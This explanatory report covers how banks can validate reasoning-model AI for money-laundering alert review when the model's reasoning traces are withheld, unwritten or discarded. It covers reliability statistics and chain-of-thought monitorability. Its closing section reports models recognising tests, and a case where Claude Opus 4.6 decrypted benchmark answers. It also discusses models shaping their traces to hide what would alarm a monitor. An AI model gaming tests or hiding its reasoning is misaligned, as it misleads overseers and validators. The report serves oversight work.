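# Validating AI models for high-stakes use when their reasoning traces are unavailable

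## What is model validation, and what is a reasoning trace?

Model validation is an independent assessment of whether a model is fit for a stated use. It starts before an organisation relies on the model and continues while the model is in service. Banks validate the models that set credit limits and flag suspicious payments, and hospitals and public bodies must do the same for software that helps to read scans or settle benefits claims. Many organisations now want to use large language models for such work, and many of the strongest of these models work through a problem in writing before they answer. This writing is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and the people who have to validate the model often cannot read it.

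### Model risk and the people who check for it

Banks have codified validation further than anyone else, and much of their vocabulary comes from *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The agencies replaced it in April 2026 with guidance that excludes generative AI, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states, but the older definitions are still the clearest.

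Those definitions describe model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs. It has two main causes. A model may contain errors, which can enter at any point from the choice of data to the computer code. People may also misuse a sound model, typically by applying it outside the setting its developers built it for. For example, a scoring model that works well for salaried borrowers can mislead a bank that starts using it for the self-employed.

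Validators are generally people who neither built the model nor use it, and who have no stake in the verdict. In a large bank they usually sit in a model risk team. They are kept separate because of incentives. The Federal Reserve and OCC observe that business users are less likely to challenge a result that works to their advantage, and may believe that model risk is low simply because the results look favourable. Developers know the model best, but a validator cannot treat them as an objective source, or as the only one. Separation is only a means, so developers may run some of the tests, provided that an independent party reviews the work critically and adds tests of its own. The Federal Reserve's 2026 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* goes further, basing the quality of validation on the rigour of the review rather than on the bank's organisation chart.

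Validators have to meet a standard that bank supervisors call "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. It requires incentives, competence and influence. Validators lack the right incentives if their bonus depends on the launch date, competence if they cannot follow the statistics, and influence if they find a serious flaw and nothing happens. The best evidence of influence is a record of cases in which validation led the bank to change a model or restrict its use.

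### Validating a formula that anyone can read

Validation has three parts: a review of conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. A small credit-scoring formula, invented for the purpose, shows what each involves:

score = 600 + 10 × (years with current employer, up to 10) − 50 × (missed payments in the past two years) − 2 × (percentage of credit limit in use)

The bank lends to anyone who scores 520 or more. An applicant with four years in the job, one missed payment and 45% of the credit limit in use scores 600 + 40 − 50 − 90 = 500, and the bank refuses the loan. Without the missed payment, the score would have been 550 and the bank would have approved the loan. Anyone who has the formula can give the exact reason for the refusal.

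A model is conceptually sound if its design and method suit its purpose, which is a separate question from whether its results have been good so far. The validator asks the developers for evidence on each term in the formula. Why should time with an employer add points, and why does the benefit stop at ten years? Do the data support treating a second missed payment as exactly as bad as the first? Do the borrowers in the development sample resemble the people who apply today? The validator also compares the design with alternatives and runs a sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs slightly and checking that the output moves by a reasonable amount. The sensitivity is easy to see in this formula, since each extra percentage point of credit in use subtracts two points from the score. Few modern models are this easy to read, and the Federal Reserve accepts in its 2026 guidance that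 for some of them, comparing the model with others or using a technical measure of interpretability may be more practical than reviewing the theory.

Once loans have run for a while, the validator can compare the model's outputs with what happened, which is called outcomes analysis. Suppose the developers expected 4% of borrowers with scores between 520 and 560 to default within a year. The bank lends to 5,000 such people, so it expects 200 defaults, but 350 of them default. If borrowers default independently of one another, chance alone would rarely move the count more than about 30 from 200, so something is wrong with the model or with how the bank is using it. The validator then looks for the cause, which might be a missing factor or a false assumption, such as the equal weight on every missed payment. Bankers call the comparison back-testing when it covers a period whose data the developers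 did not use to build the model.

Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works after launch, when conditions may change. The bank might open an online channel that attracts younger applicants with short job histories, or a credit bureau might change how it records missed payments. Monitoring includes checking the data feeds and code, and benchmarking the model, perhaps against the credit bureau's own score. It also includes counting overrides, the cases in which loan officers set aside the model's output. A high override rate is often a sign that the model needs revision.

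These kinds of evidence become available at different times. Outcomes analysis requires a year of repayments, and by then the bank has lost money on 150 more loans than it expected. A review of conceptual soundness could have caught the faulty assumption before the bank made its first loan, but only because the validator could read the formula.

### How a reasoning model produces an answer

A language model has no such formula to read. It generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The customer's deposits are", it might give "consistent" a probability of 30% and "unusual" 8%. The software picks one token, usually by a random draw based on these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. Because of the draw, the same file can lead to different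 answers on different runs. The computation uses billions of numerical weights set during training, and no single weight represents missed payments as the 50 does in the credit score.

A reasoning model is a language model that generates working text before its answer. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* describes this stage as breaking down the request and considering several approaches. The model generates both the working text and the answer one token at a time, as other language models do. Each new token depends on all the text before it, so a subtotal or a doubt in the working text can change the answer.

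A reasoning trace can be much longer than the answer. OpenAI's models use a few hundred reasoning tokens on an easy problem and tens of thousands on a hard one, and customers can raise or lower the amount with the "reasoning effort" setting. One sample response in the guide has 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning. The customer pays for all 1,186 but can read only the 162 tokens in the answer.

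Many reasoning models also use tools. The model generates a request, such as a look-up of a customer's past transactions. Software outside the model carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, both document reasoning between tool calls. A model can therefore alternate between reasoning and tool calls several times while making a single decision.

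### The running example: money-laundering alerts

Suppose a bank's monitoring software raises 50,000 money-laundering alerts a year. A reasoning model reads the file on each alert and recommends "close" or "escalate". Escalated alerts go to a human investigator, and closed alerts get no further attention. The bank pays an outside company, the provider, for access to the model. The bank is the deployer, and its model risk team is the validator.

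Of the 50,000 alerts, 1,000 (2%) are truly suspicious and 49,000 are innocent. Escalating an innocent alert takes some of an investigator's time, but closing a suspicious one is more serious because the laundering continues without anyone at the bank looking into it. Accuracy alone doesn't measure how often the model makes this more serious mistake. A model that closed every alert would be right 98% of the time and miss all 1,000 suspicious cases.

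Suppose an alert flags a restaurant that deposited cash nine times in three weeks, each time between $9,100 and $9,800, for a total of $84,600. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting a larger sum to stay below that threshold is a crime called structuring. The model recommends closing the alert. Up to four different texts might document how the model reached that recommendation.

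The raw trace is the working text exactly as the model generated it. A reasoning summary is a shorter account of the raw trace, usually written by another model. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) covers a family of models that companies can run on their own machines with access to the raw trace. The raw trace and the summary occupy separate fields of the same response, and OpenAI advises companies to show their users only the summary, after a summarizer model has reviewed it for harmful content. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes a similar arrangement for Claude, in which a different model produces the summary and the model that did the thinking never receives it.

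The stated rationale is the explanation in the model's answer. The model writes it for the reader after its reasoning, and it need not match the trace. The tool-call log lists each request the model made to outside software and what came back. When the look-ups run on the bank's own systems, the bank can keep this log regardless of what the provider shows. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates an agent's actions (its tool calls and outputs) from its chain of thought.

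For the restaurant, the four might read as follows. The texts are invented, like the bank.

| Record | Where it comes from | Text for the restaurant alert |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | The model, before its answer | "Nine deposits, all just under 10,000. Looks like structuring. But it's a restaurant, so lots of cash. Same weeks last year: 71,000. Up by about a fifth. No card takings in the file, can't tell if trade really grew. There was an alert like this in March and the analyst closed it. Probably fine then. Close." |
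| Reasoning summary | Usually a second model, working from the raw trace | "Compared the cash deposits with the customer's business type, last year's activity and earlier alerts, and found them broadly consistent." |
| Stated rationale | The model, as part of its answer | "Close. The deposits are in line with a restaurant's trade and with its seasonal pattern." |
| Tool-call log | The software that runs the look-ups | Customer profile: restaurant, account opened 2019. Transactions, past 13 months: 212 rows. Earlier alerts: one, closed in March. |

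A validator who had only the stated rationale would find it reasonable. In the raw trace, however, the model could not determine whether trade had grown and relied instead on an analyst's decision from March. If that analyst was wrong, the model has repeated the mistake, and it may do so for every customer with an old, closed alert. The summary reduces this step to a mention of earlier alerts. The rationale omits it and cites a "seasonal pattern", for which the file holds only one earlier year. The log confirms that the model retrieved the March alert and never requested card takings, but it cannot show how much the alert affected the answer. The raw trace cannot settle that either, because it may not reflect everything that produced the answer, but it gives the validator a specific weakness to test.

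The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, defines a system's "monitorability" as the degree to which people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, its outputs and any other evidence they have. For the credit score, that evidence included the formula itself, so a validator could dispute the 50 points for a missed payment before the bank made any loans. The validator of the alert model usually has the rationale and the log, sometimes a summary, and seldom the raw trace. For each of the 50,000 alerts, that validator can see the file the model received and the recommendation it made, but not the work it did in between.

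## Why are reasoning traces unavailable?

The trace behind the restaurant alert could be missing for any of four reasons. The provider may be withholding it. The model may have reached its recommendation without writing down the important steps. The bank may have received the trace and failed to keep it, or a software vendor between the bank and the provider may have it. Validators should find out which reason applies before they request the trace, because a bank can correct a logging setting in a day, but no one can supply steps the model never wrote down.

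To find out why a trace is missing, a bank can start with the bill, which includes hidden reasoning tokens. If the bill shows 1,024 reasoning tokens for an alert but the bank's file contains none of the text, the model wrote a trace that somebody withheld or discarded. If the bill shows no reasoning tokens, the model answered directly.

### The provider withholds the trace

OpenAI began the practice of withholding reasoning traces in September 2024 with o1, the first widely available reasoning model. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) announced that customers would not see the raw trace. ChatGPT users saw a model-generated summary instead, and developers who built on o1 at first received only a count of the reasoning tokens. Several competitors were more open for a while. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, so anyone who ran it could read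 its full traces. Early reasoning models from Google and Anthropic also displayed their traces, until both companies switched to summaries for their new models in May 2025.

By the end of 2025, the three US companies gave customers similar access to their models' reasoning. OpenAI supplied no raw reasoning text from the models it hosted. Customers could request a summary, as well as an encrypted block of the reasoning that only OpenAI could read. The block let the model continue its earlier reasoning on the next call, for instance after a tool had returned a result. Anthropic returned a summary with a signature, a string of characters containing the full reasoning in encrypted form, and charged for the full reasoning rather than the shorter summary. Google's Gemini models returned the answer and a token count unless the customer asked for a "thought summary", and they also used encrypted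 signatures. Providers often revise these options, so a validator should save a copy of the documentation that applied during testing.

A bank cannot use an encrypted reasoning block for review, but it may want to keep the block in case the provider agrees to decrypt it after a serious error. The provider may no longer have the key by then.

In its o1 announcement, OpenAI cited competitive advantage as one reason for withholding reasoning traces. A rival can copy much of a model's skill through distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's outputs. Reasoning traces are especially useful for this because they show how to work through a problem as well as the answer. Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained an open model on only 1,000 questions with traces from one of Google's Gemini models, after which it solved 15 of the 30 problems in a US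 mathematics competition, up from 8.

OpenAI also didn't want to show users unvetted text. It hadn't trained the traces to comply with its policies, as it had the answers, so a trace could contain things it wouldn't allow in an answer. Anthropic raised similar concerns in *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), even though it was still displaying traces. It warned that the text could be wrong or half-formed and could help people get round the model's safeguards.

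OpenAI did not score the trace during training because it wanted to use the trace for monitoring. Training software scores a model's outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If the scores also covered the trace, a line such as "the analyst closed it. Probably fine then" would score badly, and the model would write fewer lines like it but might still rely on old alerts. A provider that shows raw traces to the public has a commercial motive to train the model not to write such lines, and hiding the traces removes that motive.

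Some of these reasons apply less than others to a bank's validators. Professional reviewers can handle half-formed text, and a provider can show them a trace without training on it. The risk of distillation is a stronger reason to withhold traces. A validation sample for the alert model might contain several hundred traces, which is not far short of the 1,000 in *s1*. A rival would learn less from traces about restaurant deposits than from carefully chosen mathematics problems, but a provider still has reason to control who holds copies.

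When the provider withholds the trace, the bank still has the case file, the recommendation, the stated rationale, its own tool-call log and the token count. It also has a summary if it asked for one, but a summary can omit the step that matters, as the restaurant example showed.

### The model never wrote the reasoning down

A model doesn't need to write down everything it works out. It can name the capital of France without writing any steps, but its design limits how much it can work out this way on harder problems.

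Nearly all leading models are transformers. To choose each token, a transformer runs the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which does one round of calculation on the results from the layer below. Results move up the stack and forward to later tokens, but never back down, so the model can return a result to the bottom of the stack only by writing it out as a token. A hypothetical model with 60 layers can therefore carry out at most 60 rounds in a row before it has to write something. If it writes 1,000 tokens, it can carry out up to 60,000 rounds in a row. For this reason, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and elsewhere, treats the trace as a form of working memory that any long enough chain of reasoning has to pass through.

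Recurrent depth relaxes the limit by using some of the layers more than once. Engineers also call such a model a looped transformer. In the 60-layer model it could work as follows:

1. The first 10 layers turn the text so far into long lists of numbers.
2. The middle 40 layers process those numbers.
3. The software sends the result back to the start of the same 40 layers, which process it again.
4. After a set number of passes, the last 10 layers turn the result into a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one.

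The model completes 10 + 80 + 10 = 100 rounds for each token with two passes and 420 with ten, but a reader of the trace sees a single token in either case. The model still writes a trace and needs one for long problems, but it can do more of the work between one word and the next. Safety researchers worry most about a further step they call "neuralese", in which a model would carry its internal numbers over from one token to the next and could reason at length without using words.

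This became news in September 2026, the week OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model. Amir Efrati of The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra used recurrent depth and that models like it would reveal less of their reasoning. Efrati, whose report is quoted in the essay *Astra is hard to monitor*, relied on a person with knowledge of Astra's development and acknowledged that the effect on Astra itself might not be significant. According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI disputed the story, saying that Astra does write out its reasoning less often than earlier models but that nobody had intended this.

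Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the most specific reply, writing that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two" of that in GPT-4, a model from 2023. In the 60-layer example, two passes would stay within this limit, but ten would far exceed it. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI's position is that Astra uses a small amount of recurrent depth, with little effect on how well people can monitor it.

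Both sides accept that Astra writes less, but they disagree about why. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, sides with OpenAI on the architecture. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write out less of its reasoning. In OpenAI's previous family of models, GPT-5.6 Luna used 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody took this to mean that Sol was harder to interpret. *Astra is hard to monitor* says greater ability is only part of the explanation, because monitorability fell further than the trend across earlier models would suggest. Outsiders cannot settle the question because OpenAI has not published Astra's design.

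A more direct measure is how hard a problem a model can solve without writing anything first. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra this way on mathematics and reported the result as a time horizon, which is how long a problem the model can solve, measured by the time a human would need. *Astra is hard to monitor* gives the estimate as about 30 minutes and says that Astra's general ability would have suggested five to nine minutes. The institute had little time for the work, and it warned that the figure might be too high because Astra's training data may have included the test problems.

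Reviewing an alert differs from solving a mathematics problem, but if the estimate applied even roughly to alerts, many routine ones would fall within it, and Astra could handle them correctly with a very short trace or none. A bank cannot check this on its own alerts because OpenAI does not offer customers the mode in which Astra answers without reasoning.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined four influences on monitorability: pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text; architecture; reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores on its attempts at tasks; and training data that other models generated. The researchers measured two proxies rather than monitorability itself. One was the ability to solve problems without a trace, and the other was "controllability", the ability to follow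 instructions about how to write the trace. Controllability matters because a model that can write its trace as instructed could also leave out whatever would alarm a reader.

Unwritten reasoning improved with some changes of architecture and with lower perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens in the test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual token at position i. A model that gave the actual token a probability of 1/10 every time would have a perplexity of 10. If that probability rose to 1/8, its perplexity would fall to 8.

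Models that predict text better plausibly also do more reasoning without writing it down, because some text is hard to predict without working something out. If a document lists the restaurant's nine deposits and then gives the total, a model can reliably predict "$84,600" only by adding the deposits without writing down subtotals. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers evidence that better prediction and unwritten reasoning are strongly correlated, and urges every leading developer to publish the relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done. Developers have always tried to lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, so the correlation implies that ordinary progress makes traces less complete, even if nobody adopts recurrent depth.

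The November study also found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can raise controllability. OpenAI reported more reassuring results in March 2026, when controllability rose somewhat with model size but fell quickly with further training after pretraining. Astra does not fit that earlier pattern. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to OpenAI figures reproduced in *Astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI calls its two proxies imperfect, but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

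OpenAI's policy is to leave the reasoning trace untrained. According to *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), models now switch constantly between reasoning, using tools and exchanging messages with people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges in training, which makes it harder to separate the text it scores from the text it tries to leave alone.

An incomplete trace can look complete. If the trace for the restaurant alert were two lines long, the validator couldn't tell whether the case needed only two steps or the model had done more without writing them down. Providers' publications only partly help. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators of how good traces are and how much they help a monitor, and its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed all four.

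A bank that gains access to traces this year may find them less informative after the next upgrade, so any conclusion based on them holds only for the version the bank tested. Some banks will also get shorter traces because they choose a low reasoning-effort setting to save money.

### The bank didn't keep the trace

Suppose the bank runs an open-weight model on its own machines and is entitled to the raw trace. The model returns the trace in one field and the answer in another. The programmer who connects the model to the case-management system saves the answer, because investigators need it, but not the trace. A year later, the bank has no traces for the model's 50,000 recommendations.

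Good engineering practice can also make reasoning traces unavailable. Developers who use OpenAI's gpt-oss models normally remove the reasoning from earlier turns once the model has given its final answer, to save space in later requests. If the bank's log only copies the conversation as the software last sent it, that reasoning will be missing from the log too.

With a hosted model, a bank has to request a summary of the reasoning when it sends the case, and can't get one later if an investigator finds a mistake. The provider may also delete stored responses before the bank needs them. OpenAI's standard service has stored responses for 30 days by default, and customers with sensitive data can arrange for it to store nothing. Money-laundering files are among the most sensitive a bank holds, so its privacy team may well have insisted on that arrangement. Evidence that the restaurant really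 was laundering money might come from a police inquiry two years later, when OpenAI would no longer have the response under either arrangement.

Running the case again doesn't recover the original trace, because the model's output is sampled randomly and its reasoning may differ the second time. Twenty new runs might usefully show that the model often mentions the March alert, but they cannot show whether it did so in the original run. The provider may also have retired that version of the model.

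The serious objections to keeping traces are that they repeat customers' personal data and that the bank has to control who reads them. Storage cost is rarely a good reason to discard them. If the average trace runs to 3,000 tokens, a year of alerts produces 150 million tokens, or about 600 megabytes of plain text. Until the bank changes its settings to keep traces, it has only whatever else it chose to log, which at worst is just the recommendation.

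### A vendor stands between the bank and the provider

Many banks will buy an alert-review product from a compliance software company and never deal with the model's provider. The product sends each case to a model and displays the result on its own screens. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how governments could regulate AI systems in use, treats this separation of roles as a basic feature of the market: the company that trains a model is often not the one that serves it, and the user is usually a third party. One risk it lists is that the company in the middle misstates which model it is running.

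A validator can start by asking the vendor how much of the trace it receives. A vendor that runs an open-weight model on its own machines receives the raw trace, though it may not have kept it. A vendor that buys access from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google receives at most a summary and an encrypted block, and cannot pass on more. It may be reluctant to share even this much, because traces tend to repeat the vendor's instructions to the model, which may be most of what distinguishes its product from a competitor's.

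In this arrangement, the bank usually loses access to more than the trace. A vendor's product may copy the customer data across and run the look-ups itself, so the tool-call log stays with the vendor too. The vendor also chooses the model, version, instructions and reasoning effort, and can change any of them from month to month. In the restaurant case, the bank might have only the word "close" and a sentence about seasonal trade. Its validators could not confirm that the product had retrieved the March alert, or that the model they tested in spring was still in use in autumn.

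Several of these causes can apply at once. A vendor might use a provider that withholds the trace, leave the summary option off, and delete its logs after 30 days. A better contract with that vendor would then provide only summaries, and only for future alerts.

| Why the trace is missing | What the validator still has | Could a contract cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider withholds it | Case file, recommendation, stated rationale, tool-call log and token count; a summary if the bank requested one | In principle, because the text exists, but only if the provider agrees |
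| The model never wrote the reasoning down | The same records, and perhaps a short trace that looks complete | No. A contract could oblige the provider to report how much the model can do without writing |
| The bank didn't keep it | Whatever else the bank logged | The bank can change its own settings, and may need different retention terms from the provider. Past traces are gone |
| A vendor holds it | Recommendation and stated rationale, often without the tool-call log or the model version | Yes, up to the limit of what the vendor itself receives |

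## What can be established from inputs and outputs alone?

Whatever the reason a trace is missing, the bank can usually still compare the model's inputs with its outputs. The validator takes alerts whose true status the bank knows, records the model's recommendations and counts the mistakes. This is called black-box testing. It works well for frequent mistakes, but the number of alerts tested limits what any test can show about rare ones.

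### How many alerts a clean test needs

Suppose the bank will accept the alert model only if it wrongly closes at most 1 in 1,000 suspicious alerts. If the model escalates every suspicious alert in the test, how many such alerts must the test include for the validator to be 95% confident that the model meets the standard?

Let p be the model's true miss rate. The chance that it handles one suspicious alert correctly is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets through n of them without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model with a miss rate right at the limit could still produce a clean test by luck, and the validator wants the probability of that to be no more than 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for n gives

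n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001, n is −2.9957 / −0.0010005, or 2,995 alerts after rounding up. For small p, n is about 3/p, or 3,000 here, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

Doctors call the shortcut the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. If none of n patients was harmed and n is above 30, the true risk could still be as high as 3/n. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without complications can rule out a complication rate above 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

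Only 2% of the bank's alerts are suspicious, so 3,000 suspicious alerts means about 150,000 alerts in all, or three years' supply.

| Highest acceptable miss rate | Suspicious alerts needed, no misses | Suspicious alerts needed, one miss | Time to collect a clean test at 1,000 suspicious alerts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 93 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | Under 4 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 4,700 | 3 years |
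| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 47,400 | 30 years |

If the model misses one suspicious alert, validating it to the 1-in-1,000 standard takes about 4,700 such alerts, nearly five years' supply. The validator has to decide in advance how many misses to allow. Someone who plans a test of 3,000 alerts with no misses allowed, then extends it to 4,700 after one miss, gives the model two chances to pass. A model with a true miss rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would then pass almost 8% of the time instead of 5%.

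A good model can also fail, because even one that misses only 1 alert in 10,000, a tenth of the rate the bank allows, has about a one-in-four chance of missing at least one in 3,000.

The opposite mistake, escalating innocent alerts, is far easier to measure. The bank has 49,000 innocent alerts a year, and from a random sample of 1,000, about a week's supply, it can estimate the model's escalation rate on such alerts to within about three percentage points. With black-box testing, the bank can therefore estimate quite soon how much work the model will save, but not how much laundering it will let through.

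### Two papers from 1993

Aviation engineers ran into this limit long before banks did. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. At that failure rate, the expected time to the first failure is about 1.1 million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

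Engineers had hoped to avoid this problem by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with failure data from an earlier experiment. For one program, the trend implied that the team would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports the same diminishing returns at ordinary levels of reliability. When testers of a military command system could first predict an average of 289 units of running time between failures, they had tested it for 22 times that long. When the prediction reached 1,054 units, the total testing time was 70 times the new figure. Testing tends to find the bugs that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining bugs take longer to find because they rarely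 cause failures.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean test should lead someone to believe about the future. If the observer knew nothing beforehand and the software has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A bank that has seen a model run for three years without a failure, and knows nothing else about it, should put the chance of three more such years at about 50%.

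A validator usually knows something beyond the test results, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using that knowledge, because a deliberately cautious estimate can backfire when it is used in later calculations. Littlewood and Strigini agree in principle, but found that the conclusion then has to depend mostly on prior knowledge. To believe in an average of a million hours between failures after testing for a thousand hours, an observer must more or less have believed in the million hours at the start.

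For the credit formula, that knowledge came from the review of conceptual soundness, so a few hundred test cases only had to confirm what the design already suggested. A language model's design gives the bank no such knowledge. The bank could rely on the provider's record instead, but that justifies only modest confidence. If nine earlier models all met the standard and the bank knows nothing else, the same kind of calculation gives a 10/11 chance, or 91%, that the tenth will too.

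Both papers concern standards much stricter than the bank's. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replied for the UK's defence laboratory that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. However, it would take 30 years to show even that the alert model fails no more than once in 10,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidance for British nuclear plants that makes this the lowest failure rate anyone may assume for safety software.

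Butler and Finelli found an exception that seems to fit the alert model. If a system receives inputs slowly in real use but testers can run it quickly, testing takes far less time than waiting for the same number of inputs to arrive. In their example, a system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test needs 1.3 years of testing instead of 1.1 million. The bank receives about 137 alerts a day and could put 150,000 old files through the model in a few days. But someone also has to determine whether each answer was correct, and Butler and Finelli point out that this often takes much longer than running the software.

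### Do the bank's alerts satisfy the assumptions?

The 3,000 figure holds only if the test resembles real use in several ways. Banks can meet some of these conditions but are unlikely to meet others.

**The alerts in the test are like the alerts to come.** Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure applies to a product in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert it from one environment to another. In a bank, the environment includes criminals who change their methods. Suppose that 30 of the 3,000 suspicious alerts involve networks of student bank accounts, and the model escalates all 30. By the formula, it could still miss up to 9.5% of such cases, which hardly matters while they make up 1% of suspicious alerts. If launderers learn that student accounts work and these cases rise to 20% of suspicious alerts, the model could miss 19 suspicious alerts a year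 from this method alone, when the standard allows one.

The validator could ask for a separate bound for each method of laundering, but each bound would be looser because it would rest on fewer alerts. If the 3,000 alerts divide evenly into ten types, a test with no misses shows only that the model misses at most 1% of each type. Combining the ten bounds gives 1% overall, ten times the 0.1% bound that the pooled data support. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism in the rule of three compounds when people combine several estimates.

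The formula multiplies 1 − p by itself once for each alert, which assumes that the errors are independent. But one criminal network may generate ten nearly identical alerts, and a model that handles the first correctly will probably handle the other nine correctly too. If the 3,000 alerts come from 300 such networks, they provide little more evidence than 300 independent alerts, and the bank has shown only that the miss rate is at most 1 in 100.

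Independence also matters if the bank adds a second model to check the first. If each model misses 1% of suspicious alerts and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only about one suspicious alert in 10,000. But programs written by separate teams can have related errors, although software engineers once hoped otherwise. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were unrelated.

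Littlewood and Strigini explain that even separate teams produce this result because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 2% of suspicious alerts are hard, and that each model misses half of those and none of the rest. Each model misses 1% of alerts overall, but both miss the same alert once in 200, which is 50 times as often as they would if their misses were independent. Two language models trained on much of the same internet text probably have more in common than two separate teams do.

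**The test assumes that the bank knows the true answers.** Investigators reviewed every alert before the model arrived, so the bank has several years of their decisions, which aren't always correct. Suppose they mistook 5% of the truly suspicious alerts for innocent ones. The bank's records list those alerts as innocent, so the test of suspicious alerts leaves them out, and a model that closes them all is marked correct. That model could catch all 3,000 suspicious alerts in the test and still miss 5% of the truly suspicious alerts, which is 50 times the limit.

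The March alert in the restaurant's file may be one of these mistakes, and a model that repeats it will agree with the records. Better answers would require new, more thorough investigations. At an hour each, 150,000 alerts would take one investigator nearly 90 years. I think banks usually can't prove a low miss rate because they lack reliable answers, rather than because they have too few alerts.

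A bound on the miss rate applies only to the version of the model that the bank tested. If the provider replaces the model every six months, live use yields only about 500 suspicious alerts per version, and a clean record on 500 supports a miss rate of at most 0.6%. An update may well improve the model, but Littlewood and Strigini note that a faulty fix can make software worse by any amount, and that only another long run without failures seems to rule this out. The same applies when the bank rewrites its own instructions to the model.

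Replaying an old set of alerts on each new version helps, as long as the bank doesn't also use that set to improve the system. If the team adjusts the model's instructions after each failed run until it passes, the instructions have been fitted to those 3,000 alerts, and the pass is much weaker evidence. The bank should set aside some alerts that nobody uses for development.

### Do models behave the same way in tests?

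The formula also assumes that the model responds to a test alert as it would to a live one. This was not a concern for flight software, but it is now a practical concern for language models, because many of them can tell tests from live use. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists this among the reasons why reliable testing before release has become harder.

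*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of how well models can tell tests from ordinary use. It collected 413 records of models taking tests and 333 of models in ordinary use, and asked 12 models which were which. It scored their answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of ordinary use. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest.

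Open models can also recognize tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between test and deployment prompts in all six models it examined. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to nearly the US level within a few months.

Li and colleagues measured whether models can spot a test when asked to, which is different from spotting one unprompted or acting on that knowledge. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, also warns against treating these as a single capability. The evidence on behaviour is more mixed.

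Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes an extreme case from BrowseComp, which tests how well a model can find obscure facts on the web. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking, found the encrypted answers and decrypted them, so its score on those questions did not measure its ability to find obscure facts.

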